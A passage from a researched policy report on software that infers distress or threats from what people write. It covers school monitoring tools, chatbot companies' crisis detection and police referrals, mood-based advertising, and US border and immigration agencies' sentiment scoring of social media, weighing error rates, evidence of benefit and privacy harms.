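Only the Lawrence figures allow an estimate of precision, the share of alerts that were justified. If 800 of 1,200 alerts were non-issues, the precision was 400/1,200, or about 33%. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

A third is much better than the 8% in the invented screening example at the start of this report, but the two figures measure different things. Gaggle's reviewers should have removed some false alarms before the school saw them. Gaggle also looks for bullying and nudity, so an "issue" in Lawrence could be much less serious than a suicidal crisis, and the precision of the suicide alerts alone could be higher or lower. School officials decided which alerts mattered, and they may have dismissed some about pupils who were in real trouble.

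The figure also leaves out every crisis that the software missed. Precision in Lawrence would be a third whether Gaggle had overlooked five suicidal pupils or five hundred. To find out, someone would have to assess pupils whom the software had not flagged, for example with a confidential survey. There are probably many of them. GoGuardian's product sheet puts the share of teenagers who have seriously considered suicide at nearly one in five, while Vancouver's alerts covered only about one pupil in ten for all reasons combined. (The comparison is rough, because Vancouver's enrolment includes younger children.)

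Polk County had 72 involuntary examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities require these mental health evaluations of anyone who poses a risk to themselves or others. The figures do not include how many examinations confirmed a serious risk, so it is unclear how often they protected children rather than just frightening them. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the examinations as traumatic and damaging. Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, yet it reported fewer alerts in four years than Owasso did in one, so districts probably differ in their settings or in what they count.

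### Evidence on suicides and attempts

The research institute RAND interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others for a 2023 report, republished as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). According to the education news site K-12 Dive, some interviewees said the software had found pupils at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would have missed. These accounts are good evidence that the tools sometimes work, but interviews cannot show how often. In an essay for Time, the RAND researchers wrote that no study had checked whether flagged pupils were really at risk or how many at-risk pupils the software missed.

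One study does report fewer deaths. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, compared 65 US counties with sustained use of Beacon to 1,236 control counties. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over time so that fixed differences between them cancel out. The groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021–22 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

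The researchers acknowledge that they can draw only limited conclusions about cause. The design cannot remove differences that arose during the pandemic, and districts that kept paying for Beacon may also have kept more counsellors. The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Unless Beacon covered nearly every young person in those counties, suicides among the pupils it did cover must have fallen by more than 26%, which would be a large effect for software that sends alerts. GoGuardian also seems to have taken part in the analysis, since a footnote to its announcement (GoGuardian, 2025) begins "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data". The study measured only deaths, and no published study appears to show that monitoring reduces suicide attempts.

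In a later press release, GoGuardian (2025) cites Neosho, Missouri, where the youth suicide rate was once 30 times the national average and the district then went four years without a suicide. Before it adopted the software, Neosho had averaged two student suicides a year, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. By those figures, a district of Neosho's size with an average rate would have one suicide about every 15 years, so four years without one would be normal there. A district that buys software after an exceptionally bad period is also likely to see its rate fall even without the software.

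The companies' national totals are even weaker evidence. GoGuardian estimates that Beacon has prevented physical harm to 18,623 pupils since March 2020. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* counts 7,993 lives saved since 2019, but the company would need to know that each of those pupils would otherwise have died.

Any benefit also depends on what the school does after an alert. In 2024 a nonbinary pupil in Owasso died by suicide after relentless bullying, and a federal investigation found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. More alerts would not have fixed the district's response. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told Bryan and Lurye that extra alerts do not improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year Gaggle contract cost $328,036, roughly the cost of employing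 one more counsellor.

### Early help, outing and arrest

Schools reply that they cannot wait for perfect evidence while children are at risk. Officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with uncovering dozens of cases in which suicide or violence seemed imminent. Anne Costello, a school board member there, defended the software as a trade-off "for the greater good". The Vancouver counsellor said that families often don't know their child is struggling until an alert arrives. In the Highline district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a trafficking victim used Gaggle to ask for help, knowing that staff would read the messages.

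An alert can also reveal what a pupil wanted to keep private. The screenshots from Vancouver potentially outed at least six pupils to school officials. The pupils had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family. A Durham teacher who didn't know the school was testing Gaggle promised a pupil confidentiality for an assignment about mental health. Gaggle then alerted officials to something private the pupil had disclosed. Most staff surveyed in Durham found the software helpful, but in 2023 the board voted to stop using it. A more accurate tool might not have prevented these harms, because the software may have read the pupils correctly.

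The RAND researchers also heard of alerts that led to punishment. In one case, a school suspended a pupil with a mental health problem instead of referring them to a counsellor.

Of the pupils in the Associated Press investigation, a 13-year-old girl at a Tennessee middle school that used Gaggle faced the most serious consequences. In August 2023 her friends teased her online about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for that Thursday, she replied that they would "kill all the Mexico's". Police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. Her parents, who have sued the school system, say they could not speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

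Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the school system had not used the product as intended and should have treated the message as "a teachable moment". That is reasonable, but a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so a school that receives such an alert has little discretion to deal with it by talking to the pupil instead.

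Monitoring also affects pupils who never trigger an alert. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. In Lawrence, Natasha Torkzaban says Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Pupils who hear such stories may keep their distress out of anything the school can read. The Vancouver counsellor said pupils find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is, but if it is common, the software will miss more of the pupils it is meant to find.

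### Lawsuits in Kansas and Arizona

Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, claiming that its monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. Some were student journalists who had negotiated with administrators for months. The administrators had agreed to exempt journalists from Gaggle to protect their confidential material, but the plaintiffs say the district never honoured the exemption.

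The district had signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023 and let it end in the summer of 2025, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. It then asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer used the software. Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district did not tell the court it had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, which does the same kind of monitoring. The pupils responded that the switch did not resolve their claims. They also added new claims, including an allegation that a principal had tried to stop a pupil from reporting on the lawsuit, according to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* (2025).

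So far the pupils have won their dispute over public records. Judge Kathryn Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith when it took months to answer their requests for documents about the switch. In the summer of 2026 she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The court has not yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful, and a jury trial is due in January 2027.

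The Arizona case, *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, concerns an unsent email that a boy drafted at home to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes. The last, which he read aloud to his mother, was a threat to shoot up the school unless he got a better grade. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) reports that the district uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly, and that the principal phoned his mother in less than an hour. The school suspended him for 10 days and later extended this to 45, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports. His parents sued the district, and their amended complaint in federal court relies on the First and Fourteenth Amendments. In September 2026 Dunn described the case as pending before a state trial court in Arizona.

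In *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that schools have only limited authority over what pupils say off campus, partly because they could otherwise control everything a pupil says. Dunn suspects the boy has a strong case. The district can answer that he was using a school account and that it warns pupils it scans their email. Patterson similarly says that "open free expression" cannot happen on school computers. But Marana requires every pupil to have a school Google account, and only the boy's mother heard the joke before the software detected it. The digital-rights group EFF has filed a brief in the case arguing that such monitoring chills pupils' speech.

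### Safeguards that schools and companies have tried

Lawrence adjusted Gaggle's settings after the software mistook a photography class's pictures for nudity. Narrower settings should reduce such mistakes, but they will usually miss more real cases, and a district that doesn't track missed cases cannot tell whether the change was worthwhile. GoGuardian says that moving from keywords to AI made its alerts more accurate, but schools have no independent error rates to check that claim against.

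Human review probably removes the most obvious mistakes. But if Gaggle's reviewers checked the alerts in Lawrence, they still let through hundreds of non-issues. They see a screenshot and do not know the pupil. A school counsellor who knows the pupil is more likely to recognise a joke or a short story, provided the counsellor sees the alert before the police do.

RAND researchers found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the police at weekends and during holidays, when no staff are available to review them. Districts could pay a counsellor to be on call instead. Districts have less choice about threats of violence. ProPublica reports that Tennessee has made it a felony to threaten mass violence at a school. Schools there must consider whether a threat is valid before expelling a child, but police can make an arrest without doing so. ProPublica also reports that Georgia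 and New Mexico have passed laws requiring harsher punishment for threats against schools. In such states, a district's own limits on police referral may have little effect.

Opt-outs mainly help families with money. Owasso refused to let Zoe bring her own laptop when her father asked. The RAND researchers found that many other districts let families refuse monitoring but then require them to supply a computer. Education Week (2021) had reported a concern that poorer pupils face more surveillance because they depend on school computers.

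When reporters asked the Vancouver school district what kind of content Gaggle flagged, the district sent them links to saved screenshots. The links had no password, and they opened almost 3,500 documents in which pupils had written about depression, addiction, suicide and eating disorders, with their names visible. Gaggle now requires a login, but only after 72 hours. Until then, anyone with the link can still read what the pupil wrote. Gaggle says the delay lets emergency contacts open alerts quickly on their phones at night.

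Deleting flagged material can protect pupils' privacy but can also destroy the evidence they need to challenge an alert. In the Lawrence photography case, the flagged pictures disappeared automatically from the pupils' Google Drives, and only pupils with copies on their own devices could show that the alert was wrong. Locking the files until someone had checked them would have preserved the evidence.

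## Chatbot and social media companies that read their users' distress

Social media and chatbot companies can look for distress among far more people than any school can, and some of them sell advertising. In 2017 the newspaper The Australian obtained a 23-page internal Facebook document about reaching "moments when young people need a confidence boost". It outlined how the company could use posts, pictures and online activity to detect when users as young as 14 felt stressed, insecure or worthless, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017). The document was written by two Australian Facebook executives, and its list of moods included "useless" and "a failure" (The Next Web, *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads*, 2017). The analysis drew on data from more than six million young people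 (Cabulea, *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth*, 2017).

Facebook confirmed that the document was genuine but called the newspaper's account misleading. It said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, the data was anonymous and aggregated, and the research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also admitted that the research had skipped its usual review. The document is good evidence that Facebook staff saw commercial value in inferring emotional states, but not that any advertiser used those inferences. Predictions of depression from Facebook posts are weak, so many guesses about individual teenagers would have been wrong. An advertiser could still profit from them, because the guesses only need to be somewhat better than chance across millions of people.

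### What one conversation gives away

Facebook had to guess at users' distress from things they wrote mostly for their friends. People who confide in a chatbot write directly to a company's software, which asks follow-up questions and responds with apparent sympathy. Some users wrongly assume that the law protects these conversations as it protects what they tell a therapist.

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single conversation reveals. They took 240 profiles from a US national health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, with instructions to keep personal information private by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT-5.4 also read each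 finished transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation, depression and past counselling, with up to three guesses at each.

The model found enough evidence to guess at about nine attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. On average, it recovered a third of the profile. In the most revealing conversation, it got 15 of the 21 attributes within three guesses. Those attributes described a married 43-year-old mother with a master's degree who treated patients at a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year.

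Some of the other headline figures are less impressive than they look. Wang and colleagues report that 45% of conversations exposed all six of the most sensitive mental health attributes, but they counted an attribute as exposed if any of the three guesses was right. One of the six is a distress score with only three possible values, so three different guesses will always include the right one. The first guess was right 65% of the time for that score and 51% for how often the person felt depressed. For sexual orientation it was right 93% of the time, which may be no better than always answering "straight".

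The simulated users also confided different things from real people. The study compared the simulated conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found almost the same number of attributes per conversation (9.0 against 9.1). But the person's level of depression emerged in 86% of the simulated conversations and only 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex emerged in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. The study therefore probably overstates how much a chat reveals about mental health and understates how much it reveals about who is speaking. The real sessions were with human counsellors, so they are an imperfect guide to what people tell ChatGPT.

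Exposure was nearly the same at all three levels of distress, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more. A company also usually has more than one conversation per user. The volunteers who donated their ChatGPT histories to researchers had about 240 conversations each.

### How OpenAI detects distress and whom it tells

OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools to scan conversations for signs of danger, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context and consider any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Separately, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to distress in the conversation by calming the user and suggesting a local helpline.

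ChatGPT can also use warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about signs of suicide risk or of an intention to hurt others. In tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's own evaluations, so some contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with someone who is not at risk.

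Adults who use ChatGPT can nominate a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team then reviews the case, ideally within an hour, and can send the contact a brief message that self-harm came up, with no extracts from the chat. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a similar alert about acute distress. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 these parents also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

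OpenAI notifies the police if reviewers find an "imminent and credible risk" to someone other than the user. To respect users' privacy, it does not automatically do so when they talk of harming themselves, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Many schools, by contrast, send suicide alerts straight to the police outside working hours.

### The number of users in crisis

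In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that the first two groups included about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, since ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users.

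These are estimates of what people wrote, not diagnoses. OpenAI warned that small changes in measurement could change the estimates considerably, and that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of real cases.

If 0.15% of users really are in danger, a tool that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would be right in 1.3% of its flags, compared with 8.3% if 1% of users were in danger. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 740 of the other users. At that rate, with 800 million users, it would produce about 1.1 million correct flags and as many false ones every week.

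The software can show a helpline number to everyone it flags without waiting for a human. But a small team can't read two million conversations a week, so reviewers have to choose which ones to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material. OpenAI's announcements do not give the share of flags that reviewers uphold, which would be the most useful figure for judging the system.

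### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Staff reviewed the account and considered telling the police, but banned it without telling them.

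O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not referred the attacker's account. Its reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a referral. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account if it found it today. The attacker had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

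Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a US federal court in September 2026. The province alleges that the company's reviewers recommended alerting the Canadian police and that its leaders overruled them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this claim. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It has also refused to give the province the shooter's chats, which the public has never seen.

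Without reading the chats, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers should have foreseen an attack. It is also unclear what the police would have done with a warning eight months before the shooting. In its complaint, the province claims only that a call "could have prevented the tragedy".

A more sensitive classifier would not have changed the decision in June 2025, because the software had already found the account. If OpenAI made a mistake then, it was in the threshold it set or in how people applied it. Better detection might, however, have caught the banned user returning with a second account.

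### Arguments over wider police referral

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is about one referral for every four million users, based on the 800 million weekly users the company had a year earlier. Supporters of wider referral can reasonably argue that OpenAI could report many more cases and still refer only a tiny share of its users.

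In Florida, a referral from OpenAI led to a guilty plea. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He planned to wait for her with flowers in her gym's car park and shoot her if she refused to take him back. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that she had tried to block him, but he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers. He also told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and local detectives compared the chats with texts he had sent her. He received eight years' probation.

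The detectives in that case had a named target, a detailed plan and evidence of harassment outside the chat. Even so, some of what the man typed may have been false. He told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

Therapists offer a precedent for breaking confidentiality. In the 1970s, California's supreme court held in *Tarasoff* that a therapist may have a duty to protect a person whom a patient threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what they meant, while an OpenAI reviewer has only a stranger's written messages. Huxiu also points out that US law lets companies disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no detailed standard for when they should. The companies therefore choose their own thresholds, with little outside supervision.

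A Brazilian case shows how serious the consequences can be before a verdict. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell what he was responding to or whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

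In October 2026, sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after she allegedly threatened, in a chat with Claude, to "shoot up" the sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). The arrest report credits Anthropic's safety systems and human reviewers with finding the message, though Anthropic had not confirmed the case, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). As with the Arizona boy's unsent email, software may have found a threat that its target would never have received. Such a threat can still be dangerous, but it is harder to tell whether the writer was planning violence or venting.

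Critics also fear that wider referral will send armed police to innocent people's homes, a danger raised in Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases*. For example, someone could type threats in another person's name. People with violent thoughts may also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect to be reported, and then neither the chatbot nor the police could intervene. No one knows how often this happens.

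Referrals already outnumber emergency requests from governments for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 of these requests in the first half of 2026. The company has not disclosed how many of its 200 referrals led to an arrest, which countries received them, or how many proved groundless. Rijo notes that OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including these figures.

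The evidence supports wider human review more strongly than it supports a much lower threshold for calling the police. A referral is easiest to justify when the police have something to check, such as an identifiable target or a record of harassment. OpenAI could also send the surrounding conversation with each referral, including ChatGPT's replies.

### Laws that require companies to look for distress

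Some governments no longer let companies decide whether to detect users' distress. California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and it must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators can hardly comply without software that recognises such thoughts in users' messages.

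From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these crisis referrals they made, without identifying users, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. The count alone will not show whether a system works, because it would be highest for a company that showed the helpline number to everyone and low for one whose software missed most people in danger. The law does not require companies to notify parents or the police. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, explicitly requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts.

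In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that would have required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also restricted using conversations to train models and sharing them with third parties.

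California's requirement applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The Chinese draft called for assessing how users feel in general, which means inferring mental states on a much larger scale. Under a rule like that, a company could not protect its users' privacy by declining to infer their mental states.

### Advertising based on topics and moods

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise content and advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking, for example, might see advertisements for boots. The change took effect that December in most countries, but not initially in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, politics, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to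 target advertising.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for some adult users in the United States. It said it would choose the ads partly by the subject of the conversation, would not give advertisers access to chats, and would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. Anthropic said the following month that it would keep Claude free of ads.

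Meta's and OpenAI's examples concern the topic of a conversation, not the mood of the person having it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a beginner's running plan and mentions that their partner has just left. An advertisement for running shoes uses the topic. If the company infers that the person is lonely and shows them a dating app late at night, when they are most likely to pay, it uses their mood. The user never asked the company to work out when they would be easiest to persuade.

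The line is less clear in practice, because some topics reveal a mood. A person who asks about insomnia, divorce and debt in one week is probably under strain, and a system that selects advertisements by topic could exploit that strain without labelling the person "stressed". Meta's excluded categories may not prevent this. They include health, but loneliness, grief and insecurity are not obviously health topics, and they are close to the moods in Facebook's 2017 document.

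### Limits on what companies do with the inference

A purpose limit lets a company infer distress for safety but bars it from using the result for anything else. OpenAI says ChatGPT uses its safety summaries only for serious safety concerns, and that they are not meant for personalisation or long-term memory. Such a limit keeps the benefit of crisis detection while ruling out its most obvious commercial abuse. But users cannot check whether the company keeps to it, just as Meta's staff could not check what happened to their keystroke data.

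OpenAI also keeps the summaries for a limited time, though it has not published the number of days. A short period reduces what a hacker could steal or a government could demand. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026. Its policy (OpenAI, 2026) allows disclosure in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens life. But deletion can destroy evidence. The Brazilian farmer may need the full conversation for his defence, and British Columbia wants the Tumbler Ridge chats. A sensible rule would be to delete most distress notes quickly but preserve the whole conversation once the company has banned a user or contacted the police.

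Wang and colleagues suggest two ways to give users more control. A chatbot could end a conversation by listing what the company might infer from it, or offer a mode that limits how much it pieces together about the user. The list would let people correct mistakes or delete a chat, but the company would have to make those inferences to show them. Nobody yet knows whether such a list would change what people share.

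A ban on using crisis signals for advertising has the strongest case of these safeguards. It would cost companies little, since OpenAI estimates that well under 1% of users show such signs in a week, and it would not interfere with helpline messages or human review. But the ban would need to cover more than the crisis label itself, because an advertising system that learns from clicks could still learn which products sell well to people who write despairing messages late at night. An outside auditor could test for this by comparing the advertisements shown to users with and without crisis flags.

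Even keeping advertisements out of distressing conversations requires some inference about users' distress, because the advertising system has to receive a signal when it should show none. The safest design would send only an instruction to show no advertisements, without a reason, and delete that instruction when the conversation ends.

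## US border and immigration agencies that score social media posts

US border and immigration agencies pay private companies for software and staff to gather people's writing, mostly public social media posts. Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) have sought tools that score feelings: Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which checks people and goods crossing the border, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country.

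### Fivecast ONYX at the border

CBP's tool is ONYX, made by the Australian company Fivecast. 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’* describes a confidential product overview that the outlet obtained through public records requests. The overview includes charts of anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time. In one, a target's anger and disgust peak in early 2020. The chart does not show whether the target was angry with the government, a landlord or the new pandemic.

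ONYX also looks for "risk terms and phrases" in several languages, recognises objects in pictures and maps a person's connections. Fivecast demonstrated it on the Boogaloo movement, a far-right paramilitary group, starting from basic biographical details in a magazine article. The user enters phrases such as "civil war 2", picks an account from the results and collects everything available on it. The software then maps the account's network, which can include people who have written nothing of interest.

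CBP spent roughly $3.4 million on Fivecast software over four years: nearly $350,000 in 2019, more than $650,000 in 2020, about $1.2 million in 2021 and almost $1.17 million in 2022. The agency told 404 Media that it uses the software to analyse public information about travellers it believes may threaten public safety, national security, or lawful trade and travel.

In April 2025, CBP said it did not use ONYX for "vetting or travel application processing", according to 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*. But a May 2023 document, which CBP published the same week as this statement, lists "vetting capabilities" among the things ONYX was meant to improve. CBP did not elaborate. It may have changed its practice since 2023, or it may use "vetting" more narrowly in one place than in the other.

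Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union accused CBP of relying on "junk science". The criticism seems fair for a chart of one person's emotions, since the emotions that language models assign to posts often differ from those the writers report. It applies less well to the search and mapping functions, which don't depend on reading anyone's feelings.

*Open Source and Social Media Analysis* (2025), a CBP entry in DHS's public inventory of its AI systems, states that an officer or analyst reviews the output by hand and that the output is never the sole basis for a decision. The entry names NexisXplore as the vendor and lists the AI functions as translation and the detection of text, objects and images, with no mention of emotion. Its assurance therefore cannot be assumed to apply to Fivecast's ONYX, so the entry does not answer Toomey.

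Even the entry for NexisXplore is only partly reassuring. CBP began using the tool on 1 January 2025 and classes it as high-impact, yet the 2025 inventory lists its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and operator training as still in progress. CBP says an appeal process exists, but travellers can hardly use it unless they learn that the tool played a part. An output can also decide a case without being the sole basis for the decision, for instance by prompting an officer to search someone who would otherwise have passed through unsearched.

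### What ICE asked contractors to provide

In February 2025, The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* reported that ICE was looking for a company to monitor social media for threats and for "negative" discussion of the agency. ICE had issued a request for information, a form of market research that comes before any decision to buy. According to Sweetspot's *Threat Risk & Monitoring Services*, replies were due by 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, so the plan predated his second administration.

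ICE wanted daily, weekly and monthly reports that rated posts as positive, neutral or negative. The reports were to include the "total number of negative references to ICE found in social media", along with separate totals for threats against senior leaders, other employees and facilities.

If someone made a threat, the contractor was to search their earlier posts for signs of "a proclivity for violence". Possible signs included pictures of weapons, references to violent acts, and "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". Read literally, the list would cover a witness who posts that an agent knocked a man to the ground. The contractor also had to be able to supply psychological profiles. Judging a proclivity for violence involves predicting what the writer will do as well as assessing how they feel.

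The contractor would then identify the person. ICE asked for full names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers, addresses, employers, vehicle registrations and criminal records where available. If these were incomplete, it would accept a photograph, a possible school or the names of possible relatives. It also wanted facial recognition that could match a picture to accounts across the internet.

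Most of this was supposed to happen after someone made a threat. But ICE also asked contractors to identify people whose language might lead to violence and "has reached a level of concern". It did not define that level, so a contractor that sets it low will send ICE the names of people who were only angry.

The request limited contractors to publicly accessible material and barred them from contacting the people they watched, impersonating anyone or using software to get around access restrictions. Other items on the list would be hard to obtain under these rules, such as the content of deleted messages and the websites a person had visited before making a threat. Public pages rarely reveal browsing history. Advertising companies may hold such data, and in January 2026 ICE asked them how they could support its investigations, according to a Politico report summarised by the Immigration Policy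 Tracking Project.

The 2025 document repeats ICE's *Request for Proposal (RFP) 70CMSW20R00000002* (2020) almost word for word, including the parts about negative references and proclivity for violence. In both, ICE justifies the work by stating that threats had increased "over the last two years". Because ICE used the same sentence five years apart, it is poor evidence of a recent rise. Both documents also list Vine, a video service that closed in 2017, among the sites to monitor. The later version adds running totals of posts, broken down by platform.

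ICE's draft *Performance Work Statement* (October 2025) seeks a team of analysts who would use social media and other open sources to find people for deportation. The analysts would mainly need to know where someone is, whatever the person's mood. They would have an hour for each high-priority case, and ICE asked bidders how they would use AI, according to Reader Supported News' *ICE Building Social Media Surveillance Team to Hunt People Down*.

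### The contracts ICE signed

The 2020 request led to a contract with Barbaricum, a defence and intelligence company in Washington. ICE awarded the company $5,466,684 that March, according to HigherGov's *Internet Based Threat Risk Mitigation and Monitoring Services* (2020). The contract later grew to just over $6 million and ended on 20 September 2025, according to HigherGov's *70CMSW20C00000001*.

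ICE replaced it two days later. The agency had revised its requirements in May 2025. In June it issued a notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025), inviting small businesses to describe their capabilities. Sixteen companies bid, and a Virginia firm called Amivero won, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026).

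| Contractor | What the agency bought | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivecast | ONYX software, for CBP | Purchases from 2019 to 2022 | About $3.4 million |
| Barbaricum | Threat monitoring, for ICE | March 2020 to September 2025 | Up to $6.0 million |
| Amivero | Threat monitoring, for ICE | Three years from September 2025 | Up to $8.2 million |
| Carahsoft | Licences for Zignal Labs, for ICE | Five years, made public in September 2025 | $5.7 million |

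Amivero's new monitoring contract would cost up to about $2.7 million a year, two and a half times the average for Barbaricum's old one. Barbaricum billed for the equivalent of two to four full-time staff in any one year, while Amivero's order lists an average of 15. Even 15 people cannot read everything that Americans post about ICE, so software must select most of what they see.

Amivero's requirements also include tracking a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months, according to YAC News, which drew on an investigation by the Christian Science Monitor and the University of California, Berkeley. The requirements cover nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, and include daily summaries of negative references (Wilkins, 2026, *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*). Profiles of users can also include their locations and deleted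 messages (Maxwell, 2026, *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*).

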